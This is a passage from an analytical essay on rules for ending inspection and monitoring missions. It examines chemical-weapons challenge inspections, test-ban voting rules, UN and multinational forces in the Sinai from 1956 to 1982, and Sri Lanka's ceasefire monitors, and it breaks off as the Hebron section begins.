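A duty to give reasons is the least demanding condition. It prevents a quiet exit and gives inspectors a claim they can answer, but it does little to stop a planned exit if the departing state judges its own reasons, as under the ABM Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It can also burden an honest government, because explaining how it caught a spy could expose its own sources.

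The duty to give a reason would be more effective if the reason had to name the visit or inspector at issue and the inspectors could publish a reply. Similarly, some rules let a company dismiss its auditor but require it to disclose the dismissal.

Automatic consequences for leaving can take effect quickly because nobody has to vote on them. Sanctions might return, for example, or the other parties might be free to drop their own obligations. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) recounts how the OPCW's members responded to findings that Syria had probably used chemical weapons in 2017. They first told Syria to declare its weapons properly, and when it didn't, they voted to suspend some of its treaty rights in 2021, four years after the attacks. Syria has since regained its rights, which Britain welcomed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development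 Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

The size of the penalty matters too. In the earlier example of an exit clause as insurance, an honest state gained 10 from a treaty if things went well. There was a 20% chance that things would go badly, in which case the state would leave and lose 5. Suppose leaving also triggers a penalty of 20.

- The honest state still joins, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 8 − 5 = 3.
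- A state that plans all along to leave now joins only if it can first gain more than 25 from membership. Without the penalty, a gain of more than 5 was enough.

The penalty can't rise much further. If a state loses 30 by breaking the treaty, any penalty above 25 means it would lose more by leaving lawfully, and a state in trouble will do better to expel the inspectors. An automatic penalty can also force the other parties into a confrontation when they would have preferred to negotiate.

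Finally, some duties can continue after a state leaves. It might have to preserve its records, leave seals in place, or return equipment it received as a member. Returning equipment takes away part of what an opportunist joined for, and preserving records and seals keeps a later investigation possible. But once the inspectors have left, nobody is there to check compliance, and a government that expelled them for spying is unlikely to want their cameras left running.

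Evidence is safer when someone other than the inspected party already holds it. Under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention that sets the rules for these inspections, OPCW staff keep the detailed findings about a suspected violation, so the inspected state can't destroy them.

### Chemical weapons: one state can start an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory or under its control. The requesting state has to describe its concern and the information behind it but doesn't need to prove anything.

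1. The request goes to the Executive Council and to the OPCW's Director-General at the same time, and preparations begin once he has checked that it is complete.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three quarters of all its members must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part.
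3. The Director-General tells the inspected state which site the team will visit, at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.
4. The inspected state brings the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival. The two sides may go on negotiating there for up to 72 hours about where exactly the boundary runs.
5. The inspected state must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
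6. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more.

The voting rule strongly favours inspection. The council has 41 members, and blocking a request takes 31 votes. Tucker (2002) points out in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that absent members in effect vote for the inspection, because the rule counts all members, not just those present. If both of the states concerned sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine abstain or miss the meeting.

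The inspected state can't stop the inspection, but it has considerable control over what the team sees. Under managed access, it may limit the number of buildings inspectors can choose to enter and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of the site. It must allow as much access as it can, and where it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the team's concern in another way. John Walker of the British Foreign Office, presenting lessons from trial inspections at British government sites, told Tucker's workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access.

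Time is the weaker part of the design. The inspected state can have 120 hours or more between learning which undeclared site will be inspected and letting the inspectors in, and it need not let them stay longer than 84 hours. Tucker's workshop expected each inspector to spend about a third of that stay, or 28 hours, inspecting, and the rest writing reports, supporting colleagues and sleeping.

While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and check lorries, but they may not search people or private cars, so someone could easily carry documents out. Chemical traces are sometimes harder to remove, though chlorine disperses quickly. Greengarden mentions a team that found sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it.

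Greengarden also expects that Syria would have answered a challenge by proposing a narrower boundary. The annex doesn't allow that, since any alternative must contain the whole requested area. A wider boundary is a more plausible trick, because it would keep inspectors further from the important buildings at first and give the state more places to hide what it removed from them.

If a state obstructs the team, the inspectors describe this in their report, and the council decides what, if anything, to do. The council can also consider charging the requesting state for the inspection if that state abused its right to ask for one.

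### The test ban: a council has to agree

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, puts the burden of winning votes on the state that wants an inspection. According to Chalmers and Wingo, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote in favour, and the council has 96 hours to decide. An inspection therefore fails if 22 members vote against it, abstain or stay away.

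The same vote can have opposite results under the two rules. If a third of each council supports an inspection, a third opposes it and a third abstains, the chemical weapons inspection goes ahead and the nuclear one doesn't.

The requesting state also has to report what it learned by asking the suspected state for an explanation, or say why it didn't ask. Some negotiators wanted states to consult first as a rule, but others worried that the evidence would fade in the meantime.

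An inspection that the council allows to proceed is much harder to wait out. *On-Site Inspections*, a paragraph-by-paragraph analysis of the treaty's protocol, gives the limit as 60 days, which can be extended by up to 70 more. The inspectors may have to search as much as 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an underground explosion, so they need longer than a team at a chemical plant.

The protocol also blocks some of the ways a state could end an inspection without saying so. A state may normally withdraw its approval of an inspector, but not after it has been told that he is coming. It must issue visas within 48 hours of an application or when the team arrives. The council can later vote to end an inspection it has approved, but the inspected state can't end it alone.

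One advantage of requiring 30 votes is that a state that turns the inspectors away defies 30 governments that have already taken a position, whereas a challenge inspection may rest on the suspicions of one rival. But those votes could be hard to win. Some of the best evidence may come from satellites or other secret sources that a government won't reveal, and other members may not trust what it does show them. Chalmers and Wingo cite the US National Academy of Sciences, which conceded that the council might demand so much evidence that it never orders an inspection.

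The rules have not been tested on a real suspect because the treaty is not in force. It must first be ratified by all 44 listed states that had significant nuclear power or research reactors when they negotiated it, and several have not done so. The organisation preparing for the treaty has rehearsed inspections in the field, but the hosts volunteered and had no reason to obstruct them.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

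No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, although by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. Greengarden argues that governments with enough intelligence to bomb those sites had enough to request an inspection of them.

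At Tucker's workshop, 28 experts from eight countries discussed several reasons why no government had requested an inspection. A government that makes a request has to share some of its evidence with the council, where it will probably leak. The government may also face an inspection in return. Many countries would take a request without prior private talks as a "slap in the face", but talks would give a guilty state time to clean up. The experts also thought that every year without a request made the eventual first one look more hostile, which made governments less likely to make it.

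An inspection that found nothing could also help a guilty state. Laura Holgate, a former American official whom Greengarden quotes, raised this worry about another kind of OPCW investigation in Syria. She thought that if the team found nothing, Russia could use that to discredit the organisation.

Governments could sometimes get an answer more easily by asking privately. Britain told the other members in 2003 that it had settled some of its concerns in confidential talks, and that some states had even invited its officials to visit the facility in question. But after the 2018 nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, Britain asked Russia for an explanation through diplomatic channels, didn't get one it accepted, and turned to sanctions and expulsions. An inspection might have added little, since Britain would have needed to know which Russian site to name.

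These explanations are informed guesses, because governments seldom say why they didn't ask for something. Routine inspections, by contrast, don't require one government to accuse another. The OPCW carried out about 6,600 of them between April 1997 and October 2017, at sites that members had declared.

Denying the inspected party a veto therefore achieves nothing until some other government is willing to request an inspection. The experts at Tucker's workshop thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy. A treaty could guarantee that number by choosing sites at random. No government would then have to make an accusation, but most visits would go to sites that were following the rules.

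Exit conditions can fail in the same way. If inspections end unless a council votes to continue them, or if a penalty needs a vote, the condition depends on governments that may prefer to avoid a quarrel. It is safer for inspections to continue and the penalty to apply unless a vote stops them.

### Where the three views part

Some people would defend a state's freedom to expel inspectors whatever the consequences. But most of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how monitored parties and their partners behave, which we can test against actual cases.

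People disagree about whether parties use a right to end inspections mainly because of wars, changes of government or real spying, or mainly when inspectors are close to finding a violation. The most useful evidence is what the inspectors asked to see in the weeks before they had to leave.

Supporters of a free right to leave also think that an open departure alerts other governments. Opponents expect the alert to come too late, or expect those governments to explain it away. Notice periods and stated reasons give other governments more time and information, so much of the case for them depends on whether those governments would act.

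Governments may not obey a ban on leaving. If they don't, requiring joint termination or council approval adds little, and they may not obey a notice period either. But a conditional right may have an advantage, because a government that can leave lawfully in six months may find it easier to wait than to break its word.

Conditions on leaving could be easier to enforce against firms than between states when a statute imposes them, because a court can hold a company to a year's notice or order it to preserve its records. But a firm that signs a contract with its own inspectors can bargain for weak conditions. If the main condition is that the firm must disclose dismissing the inspectors, the effect depends on whether investors, customers or regulators care.

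## Egypt and the Sinai, from removal on request to joint termination

Between 1956 and 1982, four missions in turn monitored the Sinai desert between Egypt and Israel, each under a different rule about who could send it away. The countries and the territory stayed the same, which makes the case unusually close to an experiment on exit rules. The comparison is flawed because relations between the two countries also changed, from an uneasy armistice to a peace treaty.

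### A force that stayed by consent

In the autumn of 1956 Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt. The UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) to supervise it. UNEF's soldiers manned observation posts and patrolled a line rather than searching factories, but like inspectors they depended on consent, because the Assembly had no power to make Egypt admit them.

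The first troops reached Naples on 10 November and waited there while Egypt asked whether they would leave when told to. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, answered that Egypt couldn't properly withdraw its consent until the force had finished its task. Egypt insisted that the force must leave once consent ended, and on 13 November it put the arrangement on hold. In *Aide Memoire*, a private note written the following August, Hammarskjöld (1957) recalled telling the Egyptian foreign minister that both would have to reserve their freedom of action and hope that the question never came up. Egypt then let the troops in.

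Hammarskjöld still wanted something in writing. He would have liked Egypt to agree that only the Assembly could end the mission, but he thought it would never accept this "in this naked form". He took a vaguer text to Cairo and argued over it with President Nasser for seven hours, threatening three times to propose pulling the troops out. In the final version, Egypt declared that it would exercise its sovereign rights over the force "in good faith", guided by its acceptance of the resolution that had created the force. The UN said it was willing to maintain the force until its task was complete.

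Hammarskjöld thought this committed both sides to a procedure:

1. If Egypt asked the force to leave, the matter would go to the General Assembly at once.
2. If the Assembly found that the task was complete, the force would leave.
3. If the Assembly found that it wasn't, and Egypt enforced the withdrawal anyway, Egypt would be breaking its agreement with the UN.

So even on his reading, the text couldn't have kept the force in Egypt against Egypt's will. It would have added a debate, and perhaps a public finding that Egypt had broken its word.

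Egypt read the text differently. A week after the UN published it, the Egyptian foreign minister told the Assembly that a fire brigade can't claim the right to stay in a house after putting out the fire.

Israel's representative warned the Assembly in November 1956 that Egypt could build up "behind the screen of this Force, its full military preparations" and dismiss the force when it was ready. The UN proposed stationing troops on both sides of the line, so that Egypt could remove only those on its own side. But Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, had already ruled out any foreign force on Israeli territory. Israel never changed its position, so UNEF operated only on the Egyptian side for more than ten years.

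### May 1967

On the night of 16 May 1967, an Egyptian brigadier handed UNEF's commander, General Rikhye, a letter from Egypt's chief of staff. It asked him to withdraw his troops from the border immediately, because Egypt was preparing to act if Israel attacked any Arab country. The brigadier added that Egyptian forces had to control two UN positions that night, including one at Sharm el Sheikh, beside the strait through which Israeli ships reached the Red Sea. Rikhye replied that only the Secretary-General could order a withdrawal.

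U Thant, who was now Secretary-General, told Egypt's ambassador that evening that Egypt was entitled to withdraw its consent, but the request had to come from its government. He also said he would treat a request for the force to withdraw temporarily, or from part of the line, as a request to leave altogether, since a buffer that moves out of the way is useless. This was logical, but it left Egypt no way to get a partial or temporary withdrawal.

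Egyptian soldiers occupied a UN observation post on 17 May, before their government had formally asked the force to leave, and forced sentries out of other posts on the 18th. The sentries had no mandate to resist. At noon in New York on 18 May, Egypt formally requested that the force leave "as soon as possible". U Thant considered appealing to Nasser, but Egypt's foreign minister told him he would be "sternly rebuffed". U Thant consulted an advisory committee of member states at five o'clock, and at about seven he replied that he would comply.

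U Thant left for Cairo on 22 May and learned on the way that Egypt was again closing the strait to Israel. War broke out on 5 June, 18 days after the formal request.

The UN had planned an orderly departure that would finish in late June, but when the war began almost none of the peacekeepers except the Canadians had left. Fifteen peacekeepers died. Supporters of a right to end missions expect it to let monitors leave safely, but it did not do so here, even though U Thant accepted that Egypt had that right.

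### Whether U Thant had a choice

U Thant gave his defence in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967). His legal argument was that "task" in the good-faith text meant the force's task in November 1956, which was to secure the ceasefire while the invading armies left. The force began guarding the armistice line and Sharm el Sheikh later, under a resolution of February 1957, and Egypt had made no promise about how long that would last. On this view, the force had finished the only task that Egypt had agreed to respect long before 1967.

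The dates support U Thant, but the wording can be read more broadly than he allowed. The resolution that created the force referred to "all the terms" of an earlier one, which also told the parties to stop raids and observe the armistice scrupulously. Nobody could have called that task complete in 1967. Nasser had complained in 1956 that the UN's definition of the task was very loose. Hammarskjöld's solution was to let the General Assembly decide what the task meant, but U Thant never asked the Assembly to do so.

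U Thant's critics gained an argument in June 1967, when someone with a copy of Hammarskjöld's private note made it public. *Secret Document on U.N. Forces in Egypt Reveals Withdrawal Was Premature*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) report, presented the note as the outline of a private agreement that Nasser would not order the force out until both sides agreed that its work was done. That overstates the note, which gives one negotiator's interpretation of a text the UN had already published. According to JTA's *Thant Mum on the Document; Egyptians Claim Lack of Knowledge*, Egypt said it had never known of the note and wasn't bound by it. U Thant also denied that it had any official standing. The note is good evidence of what Hammarskjöld meant, but much weaker evidence of what Egypt had agreed to.

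The critics also said that U Thant should have stalled. He replied that nobody else had wanted to. The advisory committee could have asked for an Assembly meeting but didn't. After he reported to the Assembly and the Security Council, no government immediately asked for either to meet. A special session of the Assembly was already sitting, but it would have needed a two-thirds vote to take up the matter. The Security Council met on 24 May and took no action.

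In any case, he argued, there was nothing left to save. UNEF had only about 1,800 lightly armed soldiers available to watch 295 miles of line. It had worked because Egypt voluntarily kept its own troops out of a buffer zone, which ceased to exist once they moved in. Two of the governments that supplied soldiers to UNEF quickly told him they were taking their men home.

This practical argument is hard to answer, because an Assembly debate would not have put the sentries back in their posts. The critics are more convincing about speed, since nothing required U Thant to reply within seven hours. An open dispute about whether Egypt was breaking a promise might have made Nasser hesitate before closing the strait. But Nasser told U Thant that he had decided on the blockade some time before U Thant set out. If that is true, a slower reply is less likely to have changed much.

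Israel also had a chance to keep the force operating. It had predicted the problem in 1956, but it twice turned down the obvious remedy of stationing the force on its own side of the line. When U Thant asked on 18 May whether UNEF could move there, Israel's ambassador called the idea entirely unacceptable.

### The American proposal of 1975

After another war in 1973, a second UN Emergency Force stood between the two armies in the Sinai. This time the force's Security Council mandate had to be renewed, and renewal became a bargaining chip. In July 1975 JTA reported that Israel's government saw Egypt's reluctance to extend the mandate as a "blatant pressure tactic" to win concessions. Shimon Peres, the defence minister, was said to believe that an American presence would be less subject to Egyptian whims and would let Israel safely give up more of the Mitla and Giddi passes, the strategic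 mountain routes through the desert.

The White House's *Proposal* (1975), which Egypt and Israel accepted that September as part of a wider agreement, sets out the work in the first two of its nine clauses. Each country would run one surveillance station with no more than 250 staff. Up to 200 American civilians would check what went in and out of both stations and make sure the stations were used only for watching and listening. The Americans would also run three watch stations of their own in the passes, backed by unmanned sensors, and report any movement of armed forces to both governments and the UN force.

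Clauses 3 to 6 allowed only small arms for protection and gave the Americans freedom of movement, support facilities and immunity from local courts. Clause 9 left technical details, such as the exact sites of the watch stations, to later consultation. The rules on ending the mission are in the other two:

- Under clause 7, the United States would continue its work for as long as the agreement between Egypt and Israel lasted.
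- Under clause 8, the United States could withdraw its staff only if it concluded that they were in danger or that their role was no longer necessary. In the second case it had to tell both governments in advance, so that they could make other arrangements.
- Clause 8 also provided that if both governments asked the United States to end its role, it would consider their requests "conclusive".

The proposal doesn't mention a request from only one government. The United States could consider such a request but would not be bound by it, and could withdraw its monitors only if it decided that one of the two permitted grounds applied. Termination was therefore joint, except for this limited American right to withdraw. Egypt could no longer lawfully secure a withdrawal by its request alone, as it had in 1967.

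A government could still have forced the Americans out unlawfully by making the passes dangerous, since the United States would then have been free to leave. The clause set no notice period for that case, and it would have been hard to persuade anyone to send unarmed technicians without such an exit. But the United States would have judged the danger itself, and a government that threatened American staff would have had to deal with Washington afterwards.

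The American Congress then added its own grounds for withdrawal. *United States Participation in a Sinai Early-warning System* (Cannon, 1975), a White House file prepared for President Ford, lists the conditions. The staff had to come home immediately if fighting broke out between Egypt and Israel. They also had to come home if both houses of Congress resolved that they were in danger or no longer needed. All of them had to be volunteers, and the president had to report every six months on whether foreign staff or better technology could replace them.

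So neither monitored party could now end the mission alone, but the country that supplied the monitors had gained several ways to leave. The rule about fighting was less of a weakness than it looks, because an early-warning post is mostly useful before a war starts, and in 1967 some UN soldiers had been killed while still waiting for transport out.

### Six years in the passes

The American Sinai Field Mission became fully operational in February 1976. *The U.S. Involvement in Sinai* (1985), a law journal article, puts the mission's American staff at about 175 at its peak, below the legal limit. Israel had originally wanted around 1,000 Americans to run the main warning stations, but Washington refused.

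In 1980 both governments wanted the mission to do more, so it began verifying the new peace treaty's limits on troops and weapons. The area it covered grew from 240 square miles to over 15,600, but a year later its staff had shrunk to 137. The US General Accounting Office, the government's auditor, judged the mission "an unqualified success". It closed in April 1982, when its successor took over.

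This is a good record, but it is little evidence of clause 8's effect, because neither government seems to have wanted the mission gone. The clause may also not have applied in the last two years. The United States had promised to stay for as long as the 1975 agreement lasted, but the peace treaty replaced that agreement and kept its military arrangements in force only until Israel completed the first stage of its withdrawal, in January 1980. From then on, the mission arguably stayed because both governments wanted it to.

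### Article IV and the lapse of the second UN force

Egypt and Israel made peace in March 1979. *The Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty*, published by the MFO, which now monitors it, returned the Sinai to Egypt in stages and divided the border region into zones. Egypt could keep up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks in the zone nearest the Suez Canal, but only civil police in the zone next to Israel. Israel accepted limits in a narrower zone on its own side, with up to 4,000 troops and no tanks. UN personnel were to check compliance at least twice a month, and within 48 hours of a request from either side.

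The observers would work in Israel as well as in Egypt. Israel had refused to allow this in 1957 and again in 1967.

Article IV restricts removal more than clause 8 does. The two governments promised not to ask for the UN personnel to leave. Unless Egypt and Israel agreed otherwise, removing them required the approval of the Security Council, including the affirmative votes of all five permanent members, so an abstention by one permanent member would have kept the force in place. Baruch had complained in 1946 that a veto would protect violators, but under Article IV it would have protected the monitors.

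But the rule covered only the removal of a force, and the Council first had to provide one. The mandate of the second UN force ran out in July 1979, months after the treaty was signed. Nelson (1980), in *Peacekeeping Aspects of the Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty*, describes how the force disbanded during the first Israeli withdrawals and how the Council refused to do what Egypt and Israel had asked. Although the rule made removal very difficult, the force could still end without a vote to remove it if its mandate was not renewed, so Egypt and Israel could not preserve monitoring that neither had ended.

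President Carter had promised an "alternative multinational force" if the UN didn't act. In May 1981 the president of the Security Council reported that its members still couldn't agree. That August, Egypt and Israel signed the *Protocol* that created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) outside the UN.

The protocol kept Article IV but replaced the treaty's requirement for a Security Council vote with a reference to another paragraph of the same article. That paragraph lets either government ask for a review of the security arrangements but allows changes only by mutual agreement. According to Nelson, a review has to begin within three months of the request. A government that is unhappy with the monitors can therefore force a discussion, but it can't remove them unless the other government agrees.

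The protocol also addressed some other weaknesses in the 1967 arrangements. Countries that supply troops must promise adequate notice before withdrawing them. The force commander reports each confirmed violation to both governments within 24 hours, and the offender has 48 hours to correct it, so a small breach need not become a dispute over the whole mission. Egypt and Israel split whatever costs other sources don't cover.

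Both governments have to approve the budget each year, and each has to approve the sites that the force uses on its territory. Either government could still try to deprive the mission of money or sites by withholding approval, much as other hosts have used visas and road closures.

### How much the clause explains

The MFO took up its duties in April 1982 and was still in the Sinai four decades later, whereas UNEF's deployment there ended in war. The exit rule was one of many things that had changed between the two missions, so it may not explain the difference.

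| Mission | Who could end it | Where it worked | Relations at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First UN force, 1956–67 | Egypt, as U Thant read the texts | Egyptian side only | Armistice |
| Second UN force, until 1979 | The Security Council, by not renewing it | Between the armies in the Sinai | Interim agreements, then peace |
| Sinai Field Mission, 1976–82 | Egypt and Israel together; the United States on limited grounds | The passes, later a much larger area | Interim agreements, then peace |
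| MFO, from 1982 | Egypt and Israel together | Both sides of the border | Peace |

By 1982 both governments had strong reasons to keep the monitors. Egypt had its territory back, and Israel had free passage through the Suez Canal and the strait that Egypt had closed in 1967. Both have since received large amounts of American aid. *The U.S. Involvement in Sinai* describes American assurances, especially to Israel, as inducements to accept painful concessions, and in 1975 these included a guarantee of oil supplies. A government that expelled the monitors would have put much of this at risk under any exit clause, so a mission that either side could dismiss on request might have lasted just as long.

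To show that the clause itself kept monitors in place, we would need a case in which one government wanted them out, the other refused, and the first gave way. The public history of the Sinai offers no clear example. The clause could still have worked for years without appearing in the public record, either because such disputes stayed in private meetings or because a government didn't ask, knowing the other would refuse.

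Requiring joint termination would not have physically stopped Egypt in a crisis like that of May 1967. Egyptian soldiers pushed the UN sentries aside before their government had asked for anything, and they could have done the same to American technicians. But Egypt would then have been breaking an agreement with Israel, with the United States directly involved, whereas in 1967 it could plausibly say that it was exercising a right, and the Secretary-General agreed.

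The evidence that exit rules mattered is stronger for the period before each mission began. In 1956 Egypt delayed the force's arrival until it thought it could send the troops home, which supports the view that states are more willing to accept a mission they can end. In 1975, by contrast, a right for Egypt to dismiss the monitors would have given Israel a reason to refuse the deal. Ford told Congress that there would have been no agreement without the American role, and Peres reportedly valued that role because Egypt could not easily disturb it.

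Egypt's bargaining position helps to explain why it kept the right to have monitors removed in 1957 but gave it up in 1975. In 1957 the General Assembly was demanding that Israel leave the Sinai unconditionally, so Egypt didn't have to promise anything about monitors in exchange for the withdrawal. In 1975 Israel held the passes and could ask for something in return for leaving them.

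## Ceasefire and civilian monitors in Sri Lanka, Hebron and Ukraine

Egypt and Israel eventually agreed to terms under which neither could dismiss the monitors alone. Three unarmed monitoring missions elsewhere had no such protection, and in each case a single government ended the mission. Sri Lanka gave notice, Israel declined to renew the mandate in Hebron, and Russia blocked an extension of the Ukraine mission, which needed every member's agreement.

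| Mission | Rule on ending it | What came before | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, 2002–08 | Either side could end the ceasefire, and the mission with it, on 14 days' notice | About 18 months of open war | 13 days from the formal notice | The army's final offensive and the rebels' defeat in May 2009 |
| Hebron, 1997–2019 | Israel and the Palestinians both had to agree to each renewal | Misconduct by observers and a leaked report critical of Israel | Three days from the announcement | No new war, but no jointly authorised observers either |
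| Ukraine, 2014–22 | All 57 member states had to agree to each extension | Russia's full-scale invasion | None, beyond the known expiry date | The war went on without the mission's daily reports |

### Sri Lanka's 14-day clause

Sri Lanka's government had long been fighting the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), or Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state for the Tamil minority in the north and east. In February 2002 the two sides signed the *Agreement on a Ceasefire* (2002), which Norway had brokered. It created the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission (SLMM), staffed from the Nordic countries, and entitled the monitors to immediate access to the scene of any alleged violation. Either side could end the agreement by giving Norway 14 days' notice.

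Sri Lanka's ceasefire agreement had no separate rule for ending the monitoring mission. A party could lawfully expel the monitors only by ending the ceasefire too, which made expelling them a more serious step. But it also meant that the monitors would have to leave just when fighting was most likely.

The ceasefire monitoring mission in Sri Lanka was weak by design. *Pawns of Peace* (Sørbø, Goodhand and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation commissioned by Norway's aid agency, found that the mission began with 23 people and never had more than 45 in the field. It had no radar or boats of its own. It monitored the Tamil Tigers' main stronghold from an office in government territory, so it missed much of their military build-up. In the *Status of Mission Agreement* (2002), Norway and the Sri Lankan government acknowledged that the mission's effect would depend on whether the parties followed its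 recommendations.

The monitors did better with small disputes. In 2003 government soldiers surrounded a group of Tigers who refused to surrender and threatened to kill themselves, while their commanders threatened to send reinforcements. Monitors negotiated an end to the standoff. Local committees, with two members from each side and a monitor as chair, settled many disputes over land and checkpoints.

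### Sending away particular monitors

The Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers both found ways to remove monitors without ending the mission. In October 2003 the government had the mission's head, a retired general named Tellefsen, sent home. He had proposed a zone at sea where the Tigers' naval wing could train with live ammunition. His mission had also asked the Tigers whether a suspicious ship was theirs. They said it wasn't, but the ship turned round and vanished before the navy could intercept it.

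The Tigers removed far more people. In response to the European Union listing them as a terrorist organisation in May 2006, they demanded that monitors from Denmark, Finland and Sweden leave. These three EU members supplied 37 of the 57 monitors, according to The Daily Star's *Truce monitors asked to quit SL by Sept 1* (2006). Norway suggested a six-month transition, but the Tigers insisted on one month, the government complained in Lanka Business Online's *Tigers’ demand on EU truce monitors ‘impractical’: Sri Lanka*. The Tigers later moved the deadline to 1 September. In an interview with Senanayake, *SLMM chief asks whether LTTE wants to terminate CFA*, the mission's Swedish head, Ulf Henricsson, asked, "Do they want to terminate the ceasefire agreement?"

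The agreement gave neither side a right to reject monitors by nationality. Human Rights Watch's *Sri Lanka* (2006) pointed out that any change to the agreement required both parties' consent, and that the three countries had apparently agreed to leave without the government's consent. But the text specified only that monitors come from "the Nordic countries", not that all five take part, so a mission of Norwegians and Icelanders arguably still complied. The legal point probably mattered less than safety. The Tigers were responsible for protecting monitors in the areas they held, and few governments would leave unarmed staff under the protection of a force that had told them to go.

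Iceland had few people to add, and Norway failed to find other countries outside the EU to contribute. Norway also left some posts empty, partly to show the Tigers that their demand had consequences. Human Rights Watch's *Sri Lanka* (2008) reports that 20 Norwegians and 10 Icelanders remained, about half the original mission. The Tigers achieved this reduction while the ceasefire was formally still in force. A right to reject inspectors is therefore safer if the party using it must accept replacements and wait until they arrive.

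### War with the monitors still there

Large-scale fighting resumed before the EU monitors' deadline. On 20 July 2006 the Tigers closed a sluice gate and cut off water to people in government territory, and by the end of the month the army had begun a ground offensive. In August gunmen killed 17 local aid workers in the town of Muttur. The government did not let the monitors in to investigate, but the monitors still held the government responsible for the killings.

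Either side could now have ended the mission in two weeks, but neither did. In December 2006 Norway offered to withdraw it, and both sides asked it to stay and even expand. Sørbø and colleagues conclude that the two sides valued the monitors as a channel of communication and a "diplomatic fig leaf" while they fought. Here two guilty parties kept a mission that could no longer do its work, because its presence made them look more committed to peace than they were. Opponents of exit rights worry about the opposite problem, that a guilty party will end inspections too soon.

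The monitors also found it hard to leave. Their mandate gave them no way out unless one of the parties ended the ceasefire, whereas the United States had reserved a way out for its monitors in the Sinai. The Nordic governments could still have recalled their monitors, but one former head of mission told the evaluators that people would have accused the monitors of ending the ceasefire. The evaluators think Norway should probably have left earlier.

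The mission stopped much of its record-keeping before it closed. In 2006 it stopped publishing its count of violations, because the count gave an air strike and the recruitment of one child equal weight. In 2007 it stopped recording violations and ruling on them, and for a time it withdrew its staff to the capital, Colombo. In total it received 13,026 complaints and found 4,173 violations, 92% of them by the Tigers. Its figures fall in 2007 because people had stopped reporting violations and monitors had stopped counting them.

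### The exit in January 2008

Sri Lanka's government announced on 2 January 2008 that it was leaving the ceasefire, hours after a bomb on an army bus in Colombo killed four people. The foreign minister's statement in ReliefWeb's *Sri Lanka* (2008) dates the formal notice to 3 January and the end of the agreement to 16 January. Those dates are 13 days apart, and the agreement required 14 days' notice.

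The government's reason was that the Tigers weren't sincere about peace and had used the truce to regroup and rearm, according to Business Recorder's *Tamil Tigers ready to face all-out war*. The Tigers replied that they would respect every clause "100 per cent", as Rediff's *LTTE ready to implement truce '100 per cent', wants ban lifted* reports. Given their record, the offer was hardly credible, but the notice period was too short to test it or to organise the UN human rights mission that Human Rights Watch wanted as a replacement.

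The two weeks did allow an orderly departure. In *To the people of Sri Lanka; Thank you and farewell!* (2008), the head of the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission announced that the mission would close at seven in the evening on 16 January and that nearly all the monitors would be gone by the next morning. The mission had lost nobody in six years, although shells had narrowly missed two of its leaders. Thirty civilians can leave much faster than the UN force that Egypt dismissed in 1967, so this is good evidence only for small missions.

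### Whether the exit did harm

Five Nordic foreign ministers warned of further violence in *The Nordic countries regret the decision by the Government of Sri Lanka* (2008), a joint statement published by Iceland's foreign ministry. They also said the ceasefire might have spared as many as 10,000 lives in its first three years. The Sri Lankan government's peace secretariat called that claim "dubious", according to Sri Lanka Web News' *Sri Lanka slams Nordic claim that truce saved 10,000 lives* (2008). Even if the ministers were right, their figure covers the ceasefire's effect up to about 2005, not what 30 monitors were still achieving in 2008.

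The rival explanation is that the monitors left because the peace had already failed. A government security official told The Himalayan Times that the exit would "basically legalise the existing ground situation". The timing fits this explanation. Dawn's *Lanka peace monitors at a loss* (2007) reported that in December 2007, a month before the announcement, the mission itself had compared the violence to the level before the truce. Sørbø and colleagues found that violence had risen and fallen largely regardless of what the monitors did. *When the Going Gets Tough*, a study that surveyed and interviewed the monitors, concludes that a civilian mission basically loses its potential once the conflict escalates. It would be wrong to blame the offensive of 2008 and 2009 on the end of monitoring.

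The exit may still have harmed civilians. Human Rights Watch, which called the mission "deeply flawed", thought individual monitors had given some protection to people at risk. People in the north and east also lost a place to take their complaints. In September 2008 the government told aid agencies to leave the Tigers' remaining territory, and few independent witnesses remained there in the final months. Estimates at the time were that about 200,000 civilians were trapped with the Tigers, but the International Crisis Group later put the number as high as 365,000. The monitors would probably not have produced a better count, since both sides had kept them out of sensitive places for years.

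Researchers could test for this kind of harm by comparing abuses in districts that lost monitors in 2006 with abuses in districts that kept them, but the mission's data become unreliable around then. When monitors leave, the records needed to measure the resulting harm often stop too.

### Hebron

Sørbø and colleagues compare the Sri Lankan mission with a few other small ones, including the Temporary International Presence in the City of Hebron (TIPH), in the West Bank. The first version of TIPH arrived in May 1994, after an Israeli settler shot dead 29 Palestinians at prayer. It left that August because Israel and the Palestinians hadn't agreed to extend it. A longer-lived version began in 1997, when Israel handed over most of the city but kept control of the part where settlers live. Its observers patrolled unarmed and sent confidential reports to the two sides and to the countries that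 supplied staff.

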